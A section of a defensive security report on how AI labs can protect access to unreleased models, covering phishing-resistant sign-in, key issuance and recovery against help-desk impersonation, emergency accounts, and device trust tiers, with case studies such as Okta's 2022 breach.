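WebAuthn lets a lab register keys for a parent domain, such as lab.example, instead of login.lab.example. An attacker who took over a forgotten page at old.lab.example could then pass the browser's check, and the lab would depend on the identity provider to reject sign-ins from that address.

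The other exception is an attacker who obtains a fraudulent security certificate for the real domain and diverts the employee's traffic. NIST therefore considers a technique called channel binding stronger, since it ties the signature to one encrypted connection. The smart cards that US government staff carry use it. But obtaining a fraudulent certificate is far harder than registering a lookalike domain, and NIST accepts WebAuthn as phishing-resistant.

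### Synchronized passkeys

A synchronized passkey uses the same WebAuthn login, so it also resists MFA fatigue and ordinary relay phishing. However, a cloud service or password manager copies its private key between the user's devices. This lets the user replace a lost phone without losing their login, but an attacker may be able to obtain the key by taking over the account that synchronizes it or infecting any device that receives a copy.

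If an employee's work passkey syncs through her personal account, it may end up on a home computer that her employer doesn't manage, which could recreate part of Uber's problem. The security of an unreleased model would then depend partly on how she protects her personal account and how its provider handles forgotten passwords.

A hardware key avoids this because its private key cannot leave the device. NIST also accepts non-exportable keys stored in a suitable security chip inside a laptop or phone. For a lab, either option is better than a passkey that staff can copy to devices of their choice.

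An employee can use a passkey on her phone to sign in on a nearby laptop, usually by scanning a QR code. A phisher could copy the code onto a fake page, so NIST requires the phone and the computer to show that they are physically close, for example over Bluetooth. NIST permits a range of up to 240 metres, based on the longest distance it expects Bluetooth to reach. This rules out a remote attacker, but someone in the lab's car park could still be within range.

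Hardware keys also have weaknesses. Some are small enough to stay in a laptop's USB port, so a thief who takes the laptop gets the key too, and the PIN becomes important. A remote intruder cannot press the key, but malware on the laptop might start a login and wait for the employee to touch the key for another purpose. Most keys have no screen to show which request she is approving.

### Fallback and downgrade attacks

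Even the best method gives little protection if the account also accepts a weaker one. Suppose an employee normally uses a hardware key, but the login page also offers "try another way" and accepts an app code. In a downgrade attack, a fake page shows an error that it cannot detect her key and prompts her for the code instead. The attacker selects the same option on the real page and relays the code, so the login never uses WebAuthn.

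An auditor should ask which sign-in methods each account accepts, since issuing a hardware key to every employee doesn't disable the other methods. Cloudflare blocked the attacker because it required the key. Older applications that take a password directly instead of using SSO can leave a similar gap. Cloudflare put its own access product in front of such applications so that they would also require keys.

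Removing fallbacks is inconvenient, particularly when someone loses a key while travelling. To limit the damage from a fallback, a lab could accept a weaker sign-in method for email but refuse it for unreleased models. The identity provider would have to send the gateway a record of how the employee signed in, and the gateway would have to reject logins that did not use a hardware key.

An attacker who has compromised only a weak sign-in method may also be able to register a strong one of their own. Sakimura (2025), in *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance*, argues that NIST's rules let a user add a strong method during a session that began with a weak one. The attacker's later logins would then look more trustworthy than the original. This risk is especially relevant while a lab is introducing hardware keys, because many accounts don't have one yet, and it also arises when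 someone replaces a lost key. The safest rule is to require an existing key, or an equally strong identity check, before adding a new one.

The Cyber Safety Review Board found that some attackers used relay toolkits such as Evilginx2, which steal session tokens along with passwords. WebAuthn prevents this theft because the relayed login fails and the real site issues no token. It does not stop malware from copying the token after a valid login.

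### NIST's current requirements

Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, set out the full version of SP 800-63B-4, which NIST published in July 2025. It defines three authentication assurance levels (AALs). The lowest, AAL1, permits a password alone and is clearly unsuitable for an unreleased model. The other two differ in ways that matter for a lab:

| | AAL2 | AAL3 |
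|---|---|---|
| Proof at sign-in | Two factors | Two factors, including a cryptographic key |
| Phishing-resistant method | The organization must offer one, but users may choose another | Required |
| Synchronized passkeys | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Maximum session before signing in again | 24 hours recommended | 12 hours required |
| Maximum idle time | 1 hour recommended | 15 minutes recommended |

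An organization can therefore comply with AAL2 while many of its users still sign in with a password and a text-message code. The guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues are stricter for US federal agencies, which must require phishing-resistant sign-in from their own staff, contractors and partners. The guidelines are voluntary for private companies, including AI labs.

AAL3 is the more sensible target for access to unreleased models. The 12-hour limit would add one login a day for most employees. The recommended 15-minute idle limit would be more of a nuisance, because a researcher may spend longer than that reading a model's output. A lab could reduce the burden by using AAL2 for ordinary applications and requiring step-up authentication, an additional, stronger sign-in, when someone opens an unreleased model.

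Neither level is meant to stop an employee or contractor who shares credentials on purpose. Temoshok and colleagues acknowledge that very few technical controls can detect or prevent this.

### OpenAI's rule for trusted outside users

OpenAI now requires hardware keys from some of its outside users. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, since renamed Daybreak Access, gives vetted security researchers more capable models and versions with fewer refusals, so a stolen researcher account carries a risk similar to a stolen staff login.

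The original rule was less strict because it accepted passkeys stored in software. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), published on 30 April, announced that from 1 June individual members using the most capable and permissive cyber models would have to turn on a new security setting. The setting disables password sign-in and account recovery by email or text message, shortens sessions, and requires passkeys or physical keys.

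OpenAI later decided to require hardware-backed passkeys. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gives a start date of 1 September and reports that members who don't comply return to standard model access. OpenAI's help page gave the same deadline in August, but the company later extended it to 1 October for existing users.

Under the current rule, individual members need at least one FIDO2 hardware key whose private key cannot leave the device. OpenAI checks this through attestation, which is signed information about the key's hardware model that the key sends during registration. A passkey stored on a phone, computer or in a password manager doesn't meet the requirement. A lab could use the same check to stop staff from registering a synchronized passkey as a hardware key.

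However, the rule appears to leave a gap. Members need two sign-in methods, and OpenAI lets them keep other passkeys alongside the hardware key. They must register a hardware key, but OpenAI's instructions do not clearly require them to use it for each login. If a synchronized passkey also opens the account, an attacker who steals it may not need the hardware key.

In April, OpenAI said organizations could attest that their SSO included phishing-resistant authentication instead of having each member turn on the new setting. That is practical for a large company, which already manages its employees' logins, but OpenAI did not say whether it would test for weaker fallback sign-in methods before accepting the attestation.

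## Issuing, replacing and cancelling security keys

An attacker who can't phish a hardware key can phone the help desk, pretend to be an employee who has lost hers, and ask to register a new one. If the help desk agrees, the attacker gets a valid key for the employee's account, so the account is only as secure as the easiest way to add or replace a key.

### Attacks by telephone

Okta's *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (2023) describes a series of calls to the IT service desks of US companies that summer. The callers asked staff to reset every MFA method on the accounts of Super Administrators, who have the highest permissions in Okta. The attackers apparently already had the passwords, or could interfere with the directory that checked them, so the second factor was the main remaining obstacle.

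Once inside, the attackers gave other accounts more privileges, reset other administrators' sign-in methods and sometimes removed the second-factor requirement. They also connected their own identity provider to the company's. By giving a user there the same username as a real employee, they could open applications as that employee without her key. At a lab, one careless reset of an administrator's account could expose every unreleased model behind SSO, even if every researcher used a hardware key.

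Many recent attackers phone employees instead. IntelFusions' *Fake IT callers steal data from hospitals and law firms* (2026) summarizes research by Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks. These attacks increased sharply around August 2026. The caller poses as IT support and within minutes gets the employee's password and registers a new MFA device on her account. Some attackers try the same organization again weeks after failing.

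In November 2026, Okta linked a voice-phishing group to a new extortion site called INCEPTION, according to The Hacker News' *Okta Links ShinyHunters-Associated Vishing Group to New INCEPTION Data Leak Site* (2026). The group previously used the name ShinyHunters. Its fake login pages now have web addresses that look like they belong to a company's legal department, and its callers persuade employees to share codes or approve push prompts. Okta found that the group's phishing software isn't designed to get past passkeys or FastPass, Okta's phishing-resistant login method.

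The security company ReliaQuest stopped a similar attack on 22 August 2026, after the attacker had passed MFA. According to Health-ISAC's *ShinyHunters-Linked Social Engineering and Identity-Targeting Campaign* (2026), the caller posed as a named member of the security staff and sent several employees to a fake SSO page. One entered a password and approved a push prompt. The attacker could then see the employee's list of applications but couldn't open any of them, because ReliaQuest required a managed device. The attacker also failed to change the account's settings, which would have let them register a new key.

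ReliaQuest called the attack unsuccessful apart from a temporary exposure, in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *ShinyHunters taunts ReliaQuest after its own employee falls for social engineering attack* (2026). CyberInsider reports that the company ended the attacker's sessions, expired the password and reset all the account's authentication factors.

### Hiring and the first two keys

A new employee doesn't have a key yet, so the lab has to check her identity some other way. The strongest option is to compare her face and government ID with the hiring record in person, then hand her the keys. For a remote employee, the lab could do the check by video, mail the keys to a verified address and send the activation code separately. This is more convenient, but its security depends on the video check and the delivery.

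Okta recommends issuing physical keys that the company has already registered to the employee's account, so that the employee never needs a temporary password or text-message code. Microsoft's identity provider, Entra, used to make this harder by requiring another MFA method, such as text messages, before a user could register a passkey. Microsoft's *Users can register a passkey or passwordless sign-in* (2026) announces the end of that requirement, with a gradual rollout from November 2026. A lab that enrolled staff under the old requirement should check that it later removed any text-message method.

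Temoshok and colleagues recommend encouraging users to keep at least two separate means of authentication, so that losing one doesn't lock them out. Suppose a lab has 4,000 staff, each with a 5% chance of losing any given key in a year. With one key each, the lab would handle 200 recoveries a year. With two keys each, lost independently, the chance of losing both would be 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05), which means 10 recoveries a year. An impostor's call would look routine among 200 recoveries a year, or about four a week, but with only 10 the lab could investigate every request.

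In practice, the losses are not independent, because an employee may keep both keys on one keyring or lose them in the same burglary. If one in five employees who lost their first key lost the second with it, the lab would have 40 recoveries instead of 10.

The figure of 10 also includes people who lose one key in March and the other in October. If staff replaced each lost key within a week, independent losses would lock someone out only about once every two or three years. Nearly all lockouts would then come from losing both keys together, so where staff keep the spare matters a great deal. Biometric Update describes a two-key pack that Yubico, which makes YubiKeys, introduced for OpenAI's outside cyber users. One key is designed to stay in a laptop, so an employee who carries the other in her laptop bag could lose both at once. A better place for the second key is at home or in a locked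 drawer at the office.

### Checking the key's model

When an employee registers a key, the lab can use attestation, as OpenAI does for its outside cyber users, to reject any type of key it hasn't approved. NIST advises against blocking members of the public whose devices don't support attestation, but a lab that buys keys for its staff can choose keys that do.

Unit 42's *Pass the Passkey* shows that malware on a computer can take over accounts by misusing the setup and recovery processes for Google's synchronized passkeys. This is one reason to exclude synchronized passkeys.

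However, attestation doesn't show who holds the key, and an attacker can buy the approved key model from a shop. Some business keys can also disclose an individual serial number to the employer's identity provider. A lab that requires this can reject any key that isn't from its own stock, so an attacker who tricked his way into an employee's security settings would still need to obtain one of the lab's keys.

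### Adding a key later

An employee may need to add a key when she gets a new laptop or an old key wears out. *Welcome to BlackFile* (Larsen, McLellan and colleagues, 2026) describes a group that exploited this process and targeted dozens of organizations in North America, Australia and the UK. Its callers posed as IT staff, often rang employees on their personal mobile phones, and cited a mandatory move to passkeys. The attacker used relay phishing to sign in as the employee, then immediately opened her security settings and registered his own MFA device.

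*Vishing actors target Entra passkey enrollment* (Bordjiba, 2026) analyses software that another group built to imitate Microsoft's passkey setup. The fake pages ask the employee to save a "recovery key" of random words, which has no function. This probably keeps her busy while the attacker registers his own passkey on her account. Bordjiba worked out the sequence from the software's code and had not directly observed compromised Microsoft accounts.

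The trick also weakens a standard safeguard. NIST requires identity providers to notify users of a new authenticator through a channel separate from the one used to add it. In the attack Bordjiba describes, Microsoft sends the employee a genuine email about the new passkey, but she is expecting one, so she has no reason to worry. A lab could make the notice more useful by including the key's model and the location of the computer that registered it, and by copying the security team.

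It is better to stop the attacker from registering a key at all. NIST's rule requires anyone adding a key to sign in at the highest assurance level the account can currently reach, or at the new key's level if that is lower. An employee who already has a hardware key must therefore use it, or something equally strong, to add another. The gap Sakimura identified remains for accounts still moving to a strong method.

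Okta suggests a series of rules for such a transition. The first allows changes only from a managed device after a phishing-resistant sign-in. Temporary rules cover staff who can't yet do this, for example by requiring an identity check, and a final rule blocks everyone else. The lab can move people to the first rule as they receive their keys.

If an attacker adds a device, changing the password and cancelling sessions won't remove it. Most recovery playbooks don't account for this, according to a specialist quoted by SC Media. The security team should review every sign-in method on the account and delete any that the employee can't produce.

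### Losing one key

An employee who loses a key should report it at once, and the lab should treat it as stolen. NIST recommends setting a time limit for cancelling compromised authenticators and allows users to report a loss after authenticating with just one factor. This could let someone else get an employee's key cancelled, but NIST considers that usually less serious than leaving a compromised key active. An employee with two keys can still sign in with the other if one is cancelled by mistake.

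She can then use the second key to register a replacement, so nobody at the help desk has to judge whether she is genuine. If she has left the second key at home, the lab could check her identity in person and lend her a key that expires automatically. *BeyondCorp 5* (Escobedo, Beyer and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar system for laptops at Google. Employees could borrow a laptop from a station for up to five days, after which the system revoked its certificate.

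### Losing both keys

An employee who has lost both keys must prove her identity without them, and this is the step an impostor will try to imitate. The main checks have different weaknesses:

| Check | Main advantage | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Office visit with ID | The impostor has to show up | Remote staff may live far away |
| Live video with ID | Works almost anywhere | Forged ID or face-swapping software |
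| Call back to a number on file | Defeats a faked caller ID | A SIM swap |
| Manager's confirmation | The manager knows her | The attacker may deceive the manager too |
| Approval by a second employee | One deceived or bribed agent can't complete the reset | The second person may approve out of habit |
| Waiting period | The real employee has time to object | Delays work, and she may miss the notice |

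*Guidance from the Frontlines* (2026), from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, combines several of these. The employee holds her government ID beside her face on a live video call, and her manager approves the reset through a separate channel. If video isn't possible, she may have to come in person. Help desk agents must also call back anyone who phones for a password reset. Mandiant warns against accepting an employee number, Social Security number or manager's name as proof, because ShinyHunters already has such information from earlier breaches.

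Mandiant recommends the video check as a temporary measure when risk is heightened. A lab has good reason to make it permanent for anyone who can use an unreleased model, especially because some callers call again after a failed attempt.

Automated checks are another option. A recovery service that Microsoft (2026) made generally available in May uses outside verification companies to compare a user's face with her government ID. This removes the agent whom a caller might persuade, but the lab then depends on the vendor to detect forged documents and fake video.

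NIST's rules allow weak methods of account recovery, including codes sent by text message, which last up to 10 minutes, and by email, which last up to 24 hours. An account that meets AAL3, the level that requires a phishing-resistant key, usually has the same recovery requirements as an AAL2 account. But if the account's owner initially went through NIST's strictest identity check, which is done in person, recovery requires comparing her face or another biometric with the sample collected then. A lab could apply this stricter rule to all staff with access to unreleased models.

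An office visit is the safest default for these staff. If that is impractical, the lab could require a video check, the manager's confirmation and a second employee's approval, with software that blocks the reset until both people approve. It could restore the employee's email immediately but wait another day to restore access to unreleased models, and notify her and her manager in the meantime. Okta also advises companies to prevent ordinary help-desk staff from resetting the accounts of highly privileged administrators, and to set an alert for whenever all of a user's MFA factors are reset.

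Self-service recovery needs the same care. Okta has tracked a group, active since at least June 2026, that looks for companies with a password-reset link on their public login page. The attacker starts a reset while on the phone with the employee and persuades her to approve it, so he doesn't need a fake login page. Okta argues that companies can remove the link once staff have phishing-resistant methods on more than one device.

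### Leaving the company

When someone leaves, the lab should disable her SSO account. Ideally, the HR system does this automatically at the end of her last day. If she is dismissed, it should happen no later than the meeting where she is told. The phishers who attacked Twilio in 2022 also texted former employees, so forgotten accounts are a realistic target.

The lab should collect her keys, but removing their registrations matters more, because a hardware key can't unlock an account once the identity provider stops accepting it.

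Disabling a departing employee's SSO account may still leave her with other ways to get access. Mandiant recommends finding and limiting "local accounts", which applications manage outside the company's main identity provider. The lab must also revoke API keys she created and end her live sessions. It needs a separate trigger for cancelling contractors' access, because its HR system may not record when they leave their own employer.

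### Emergency accounts

An emergency account, also called a "break glass" account, lets administrators into the identity provider when normal sign-in fails. Microsoft lists several reasons to have one, including an outage at a connected identity provider, a mobile network failure and the departure of the last person with full administrative access. Without one, a lab could lock itself out of the system it needs to fix the problem.

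Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts with full administrative rights. They should use a phishing-resistant sign-in method that differs from the one administrators normally use, so that one failure doesn't disable both. They should also be exempt from access policies that could block them, such as a requirement for a compliant device. This exemption makes them very attractive to attackers, so physical storage and monitoring have to replace some of the usual checks.

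The security company NVISO (2024) advises registering several security keys to one account and storing them so that nobody can use one alone. The keys belong in fireproof safes at separate locations. For example, two people can each know half of a safe's combination.

Microsoft recommends sending an alert whenever someone signs in to an emergency access account, then reviewing whether the sign-in was a drill, a real emergency or misuse. The alert should go to several people through a channel that still works when the identity provider is down.

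The lab should test the accounts at least every 90 days and after relevant staff changes. Microsoft's drill checks that authorized staff can sign in and perform administrative tasks, that the alerts work, and that nobody has registered a personal phone to an account. The lab should also update the list of authorized people and change a safe's combination when someone who knows it leaves.

Nobody needs to prompt a model from an emergency account, so the inference gateway can refuse its requests. Someone with the account's full administrative rights could still register a new key on a researcher's account and sign in as her. The review after each use should therefore check every sign-in method that the emergency account added or changed.

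## Checking the device before granting access

In August 2026, an attacker who targeted ReliaQuest got past MFA but couldn't open any applications, because the company also required a managed device. A managed device is a computer or phone that the employer has enrolled, configures and can lock. A similar rule would probably have stopped the attacker at Uber, who used a password stolen from a contractor's infected personal device, because the attacker would also have needed a company computer.

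To apply such a rule, a lab has to check separately that a laptop belongs to the company and that it is in a safe state. An employee's home computer may be in a safe state but unknown to the lab, and a thief may have a company laptop with every patch installed.

### Device certificates

A company can recognize its laptops by giving each one a device certificate, a signed file that links the laptop to a public key. The laptop holds the matching private key and signs fresh data with it each time it connects, much as a hardware key does at login.

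Unlike the certificate, the private key is secret. If the laptop keeps the key in an ordinary file, malware can copy the key and certificate to another computer, which will then look like the company's laptop. An employee could also copy them to make her home computer pass the check.

A security chip prevents this copying. Most Windows business laptops have a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), and Apple's devices have a Secure Enclave. The chip signs with the private key but doesn't let anyone export it, so an attacker needs the laptop itself or control of it. According to Apple, erasing a device permanently destroys such a key, even if the owner later restores a backup to the same device. Malware on the laptop can still use the key by requesting signatures from the chip, as the browser does.

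The company also needs evidence that the key is in a chip. Microsoft's *TPM Key Attestation* explains that someone with administrator rights on a Windows computer can easily pass off a software key as a chip-protected one. Attestation addresses this, as it does for hardware keys, but here the chip or its manufacturer certifies the laptop and its key.

Weeks (2026), in *Automated Certificate Management Environment (ACME) Device Attestation Extension*, describes a way to automate the check. The document is a draft internet standard and still a work in progress, but Apple already supports the method. In simplified form, it has four steps:

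1. The laptop asks the company's certificate server for a certificate and gives its serial number.
2. The server replies with a random value of at least 128 bits, which serves the same purpose as the challenge in a WebAuthn login.
3. The laptop returns an attestation that covers the random value, the serial number and its new public key.
4. The server checks that it trusts the signer and that all three items match the request, then issues the certificate.

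Weeks also lets a company accept other proof from laptops that can't attest, so it can count those laptops before enforcing the rule. This is sensible during a rollout, but an attacker may also be able to use the alternative until the company removes it.

Google had another safeguard against copied certificates. If a certificate appeared on a second device, Google's inventory system detected that the device's other identifiers didn't match and lowered its trust in the device, according to Osborn and colleagues. An attacker who also faked those identifiers might have avoided detection, so this check is better as a backup to a chip than as a replacement for one.

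### Posture checks

A certificate identifies the laptop but doesn't show its security state, called its device posture. Companies usually learn about posture from a management program on the laptop, which reports settings and software versions to a central server that checks them against the company's rules. Hardware can attest to some of the same facts, which makes them much harder to fake.

| Posture check | Usual source | What hardware can attest |
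|---|---|---|
| Operating system version | Laptop's own report | Yes, on recent Apple devices |
| Secure boot, which allows only approved software to start the computer | Laptop's own report or attestation | Yes, on recent Macs and many Windows laptops |
| Protection of system code against tampering | Laptop's own report or attestation | Yes, on recent Macs and many Windows laptops |
| Disk encryption | Laptop's own report or attestation | On many Windows laptops, as of the last restart |
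| Screen lock and PIN | Laptop's own report | Generally no |
| Browser version and installed programs | Laptop's own report | Generally no |
| Security software is running and has found no infection | The security software's report | Generally no |

On Windows, the attested checks rely on a record that the TPM keeps as the computer starts. *Using Device Health Attestation Settings as Part of Your Intune Compliance Policy* (Lane, 2018) lists three: code integrity, Secure Boot and BitLocker (Windows' disk encryption). Intune, Microsoft's device management service, can require any of them. It can also check for BitLocker in a simpler way, but Microsoft considers the attested check more secure.

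The attested check can be out of date because the TPM records the encryption state only at startup. Microsoft warns that a laptop that has just finished encrypting its disk will fail the check until it restarts. Presumably, a laptop whose user turns encryption off could also keep passing until its next restart.

Apple's *Deploy Managed Device Attestation* gives FileVault, the Mac's disk encryption, as an example of an attested property, but Apple's list of attested properties omits it. A lab should therefore treat FileVault status as self-reported unless its own tests show otherwise.

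Rules can also go out of date. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cybersecurity agency, publishes a template called *Windows 10/11 compliance policy* that organizations can adapt. It requires all three attested Windows checks, but its minimum operating system version is a Windows 10 build from 2021. A lab that copied that minimum and never raised it would accept laptops missing years of security patches.

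### Google's inventory and trust tiers

Google's early system gave certificates only to trusted devices, so a valid certificate was enough for access. Google (2019) describes two problems with this approach. If certificates lasted a year, a new security requirement could take a year to reach every device. If a laptop fell out of compliance, Google could only revoke its certificate, which cut off all its access at once. Google therefore used the certificate only to identify the device and used a separate system to determine how far to trust it.

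Osborn and colleagues describe that system as having two main parts. The Device Inventory Service collects information about every device. Some of it comes from automatic observation, such as the latest security scan, and IT staff enter the rest, such as a laptop's assigned owner. The Trust Inferer analyses this information and sets the highest trust tier each device can reach.

Each application has a minimum tier, and its gateway refuses devices below that tier. The Trust Inferer reevaluates a device when its state changes or when expected updates stop arriving. Because it determines tiers before devices request access, Google was once able to block devices that might be vulnerable to Stagefright, a group of Android flaws, before they tried to connect.

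By 2016 the inventory had received billions of changes from more than 15 data sources, totaling over 80 terabytes. It typically received about three million changes a day.

Google had trouble working out which records described the same device. Its asset database identified a laptop by its serial number, the disk encryption system by the hard drive's serial number, and the certificate authority by a fingerprint of the certificate. Nothing connected these records until a program on the laptop reported several of the identifiers together. Technicians also moved drives and motherboards between machines during repairs, so one record could end up describing two laptops, and sometimes a person had to inspect the hardware to separate them.

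Osborn and colleagues warned that mismatched data on a tiny fraction of devices could lock hundreds or even thousands of employees out of applications they needed. Google (2019) reports that it audited its whole fleet before introducing BeyondCorp and continued with smaller audits afterwards. A lab has far fewer laptops than Google, but it may have almost as many kinds of record to reconcile. Google's *Preparing for a BeyondCorp world* suggests that a company could easily have ten or more sources of data about one device, and recommends starting with new devices because their data is easier to get right from the beginning.

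Google also had to cut its tiers from four to three because employees couldn't tell which one they needed. The original two middle tiers were meant to let an application offer some functions to less trusted devices. The remaining tiers are Untrusted, Basic Access and Highly-Privileged Access. Basic Access requires an approved operating system version, for example, and Highly-Privileged Access adds requirements such as disk encryption and the latest security patches.

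### Example tiers for a lab

No lab has published a scheme that links device tiers to particular models. Anthropic has disclosed several device controls, but not which models they protect. The following scheme is an example. It has three tiers because Google's fourth tier caused a lot of confusion.

| Device | Requirements | Unreleased models it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Personal phone | None, because the lab doesn't manage it | None |
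| Managed laptop | Chip-held certificate key, encrypted disk, recent patches, security software | General internal models |
| Hardened laptop | All of the above, plus attested secure boot, approved programs only, no administrator rights for the user and faster patching | General internal models and the most restricted ones |

The most restricted models might include helpful-only versions and new models that the lab hasn't yet tested for dangerous abilities. Most staff need neither, so the lab could give hardened laptops to a small group without imposing strict rules on everyone else.

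The lab can't tell whether an employee's personal phone is infected, and it has little right to inspect it. Blocking personal phones avoids this risk, but it is inconvenient for an employee who wants to ask the internal model a quick question on the train. If staff need mobile access, the lab could issue managed phones and put them in the middle tier.

A researcher who can't install her usual tools on a hardened laptop may copy the restricted model's output to another machine, where the lab has less control over it. The lab could reduce this temptation by approving common research tools in advance and by moving people off hardened laptops when their projects end.

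GitLab, which makes software for managing code, outlines a similar arrangement for administrators with the most sensitive access in *Identity Architecture Boundaries*. The arrangement combines managed and monitored devices with hardware keys, separate administrator accounts and read-only access by default. For one group of systems, a second person must also verify each temporary increase in permissions. The separate account is worth copying because an employee who reads her email under another account is less likely to expose the restricted one to phishing.

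The inference gateway has to apply the tiers to programs as well as browsers, or an employee could avoid the device check by sending prompts from a script. At Google, native applications go through the same authorization as web pages, because their APIs are also behind the access gateways.

### A laptop that misses a patch

Suppose a lab gives staff seven days to install an ordinary security patch on a managed laptop but only three days on a hardened one. A researcher with a hardened laptop keeps postponing the restart that would finish the installation.

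- **Day 0:** The patch comes out. The laptop downloads it and asks her to restart.
- **Day 2:** A warning tells her that she will lose the most restricted models tomorrow, and gives her a button to restart.
- **Day 3:** The laptop drops to the managed tier. She can still use general internal models.
- **Day 6:** She gets another warning.
- **Day 7:** The laptop loses all unreleased models and can reach only the services that will help her repair it. The page that refuses her request links to instructions.
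- **Repair:** She restarts, the laptop reports its new version, and the lab restores both levels of access.

Several of these steps come from Google, which warns users before their devices lose trust and links to repair instructions on the access-denied page. *Building a Healthy Fleet* (King, Janosko and colleagues, 2018), another BeyondCorp paper, explains why a laptop that fails the checks still needs some access. It can't become trustworthy without downloading software, but the software server is a sensitive system. Google therefore gives devices it recognizes but doesn't trust an "Identified" state, which lets them reach only part of that server.

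Restoring access should be quick, or staff will look for ways around the rule. Google's gateways typically received a change in less than a second, but changes could take several minutes when the inventory had to poll another system for the data.

The grace period also gives attackers time. If criminals are already exploiting a flaw, the lab should shorten the deadline to hours or cut off vulnerable laptops immediately. By default, Intune marks a device as noncompliant as soon as it detects a problem, according to Microsoft's *Configure actions for noncompliant devices in Intune*. That is too strict for most patches, since everyone in a meeting when the rule changed could lose access. In every case, the cut-off should also apply to chat sessions that are already open.

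### Okta's January 2022 breach

In January 2022, an attacker took control of a workstation belonging to Sitel, which supplied customer support engineers to Okta. The computer was already logged in to Okta's systems. The attacker operated it through RDP, a Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely, and took screenshots that Lapsus$ published in March. Okta (2022) compared this to a stranger sitting down at a computer left unattended in a coffee shop.

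In the January 2022 breach, the attacker could use the engineer's own machine, so he had no need to copy a session token to another one. People sometimes describe the breach as a theft of session tokens, perhaps because stolen tokens were central to Okta's separate breach in 2023. The attacker had also tried to get into an account directly. On 20 January, Okta received an alert that someone had added a password to a Sitel engineer's account from a new location. The attempt failed because the engineer didn't accept an MFA challenge, and Okta suspended the account 70 minutes after the alert.

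Okta's final investigation found that the attacker controlled the workstation for 25 consecutive minutes on 21 January. In that time he used a support tool called SuperUser to reach two customers' tenants, their separate environments within Okta. He also saw limited information in Slack and other applications. Okta reported that he failed to change any settings, reset any passwords or MFA methods, or impersonate a customer's users.

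Okta's first, worst-case estimate had been much higher, at 366 customers, or about 2.5% of the total. Investigators knew that the attacker had been inside Sitel's systems at some point between 16 and 21 January, so they counted every customer whose tenant any Sitel employee had opened through SuperUser in those five days. Okta acknowledged in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022) that this included all of Sitel's legitimate support work.

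Neither a device certificate nor a session bound to the workstation would have stopped the attacker, because he was using the engineer's real computer.

A posture check might have worked. The attackers disabled security software at Sitel before running Mimikatz, a tool that steals Windows passwords, according to a leaked timeline from Mandiant's investigation described in IT Pro's *Leaked report on Okta breach reveals finer details of LAPSUS$ operation*. If they did this on the engineer's workstation, a check that security software was running could have cut off the workstation's access to Okta. The first recorded RDP connection with the engineer's account was on 19 January, two days before the 25 minutes of control, so even a daily check might have been fast enough. The check would have failed if the attackers had left the software running or faked its reports.

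Okta could do little to check the workstation because Sitel owned and managed it. Okta warned Sitel on 21 January but didn't receive a summary of the investigation until 17 March. The full report arrived on 22 March, about nine hours after the screenshots appeared. Okta then ended its relationship with Sitel and decided to directly manage all outside companies' devices that could reach its customer support tools. This would let Okta disable remote control, look for missing security software and examine a suspicious computer without waiting for a contractor.

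An intruder could do a lab some damage in 25 minutes, since sending a prompt every 30 seconds could get 50 answers from an unreleased model. A contractor's workstation should therefore meet the same requirements as an employee's, whoever pays for it.

### False and outdated reports

Posture checks are least reliable on compromised laptops, because malware with administrator rights may be able to alter what the management program reports. The server could receive a report that a laptop is encrypted, patched and running working security software while an intruder controls it.

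Device checks in commercial products have had weaknesses too. InfoconDB's *Zero Trust, Total Bust* describes a 2025 conference talk on zero trust products from companies including Zscaler, Netskope and Check Point. The speakers demonstrated ways to bypass device posture checks, such as faking a computer's hardware identifier.

Hardware attestation is a good defence against false reports from a device. Apple designed its version to protect against a compromised device that misreports its properties, sends another device's identifiers or reuses an outdated attestation. But attestation covers only a short list of facts, so a Mac can correctly attest that it started with approved software and the latest operating system while malware in the user's account copies everything on the screen.

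Security software can catch some of what attestation misses, especially if it sends its records to a central server before an intruder can disable it. King and colleagues recommend this design. Google's incident response team can revoke trust in any machine that behaves maliciously. A lab should treat missing reports as a failure, because an attacker may find it easier to stop reports than to forge them.

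By default, Intune treats a device's last compliance report as valid for 30 days, according to Microsoft, though administrators can choose any period from one to 120 days. An attacker who stopped a laptop's reports the day after it passed could keep its compliant status for another four weeks. Intune also counts a device as compliant by default if nobody has assigned it a policy. Microsoft advises companies to change that setting if they use compliance to control access, and an auditor should check whether they did.

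Even one day is a long time for the most restricted models. Apple describes a design in which the application queries the management server about the device when it connects, and may store the answer for a limited time to avoid repeated delays. A lab could require an answer from the past few minutes for restricted models and accept an older one for general models. The answer is only as current as the laptop's last report to the server, so the lab needs frequent reports as well as frequent queries.

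### Privacy objections

Staff may reasonably object to software that monitors their computers. A program that can list installed applications may reveal that someone uses a medical app or is looking for a job, and security software often collects much more. Attestation raises a different concern because it discloses the device's permanent serial number, which lets anyone with the records track the device over time.

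Weeks recommends leaving permanent identifiers out of certificates unless the company has a specific need for them. The draft also advises against keeping the full attestation after the check, and requires companies to disclose any materially different use of the data. This conflicts somewhat with Google's approach, since Osborn and colleagues consider historical device data essential for investigating incidents. The breach at Sitel shows how hard it is to establish what happened without good records.

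A reasonable compromise is to keep the results of security checks for a fixed period, delete details that the lab doesn't need, and restrict who can search the rest. The lab should also tell staff exactly what it collects. Google found that explaining its criteria and the threat each control addresses helped win support from employees and other teams.

The objection is strongest for personal devices. Apple's attestation leaves out the serial number for devices enrolled through User Enrollment, its option for employee-owned devices. The example tiers avoid most of the problem because personal phones get no access to unreleased models, so the lab has no reason to monitor them. Employees have a weaker case against security monitoring on a laptop that the lab owns and issues for work with a dangerous model, but their case against managers using the data to count their working hours is no weaker.

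### Staff locked out by faulty checks

A device check can wrongly reject a laptop that meets the requirement. Microsoft documents a case in which Windows 10 computers had Secure Boot turned on, as the rule required, but Intune marked them as noncompliant because their security chips or firmware didn't support the attested check. The users couldn't fix this themselves.

A mistake in a rule is worse because it can affect everyone within seconds. If a lab with 4,000 laptops mistyped a minimum version number, it could lock out its whole staff, including the people who need to correct the error. Even a rule that wrongly rejected 1% of the laptops would lead to 40 urgent calls to the help desk. Those calls would make an impostor harder to spot and put agents under pressure to grant exceptions.

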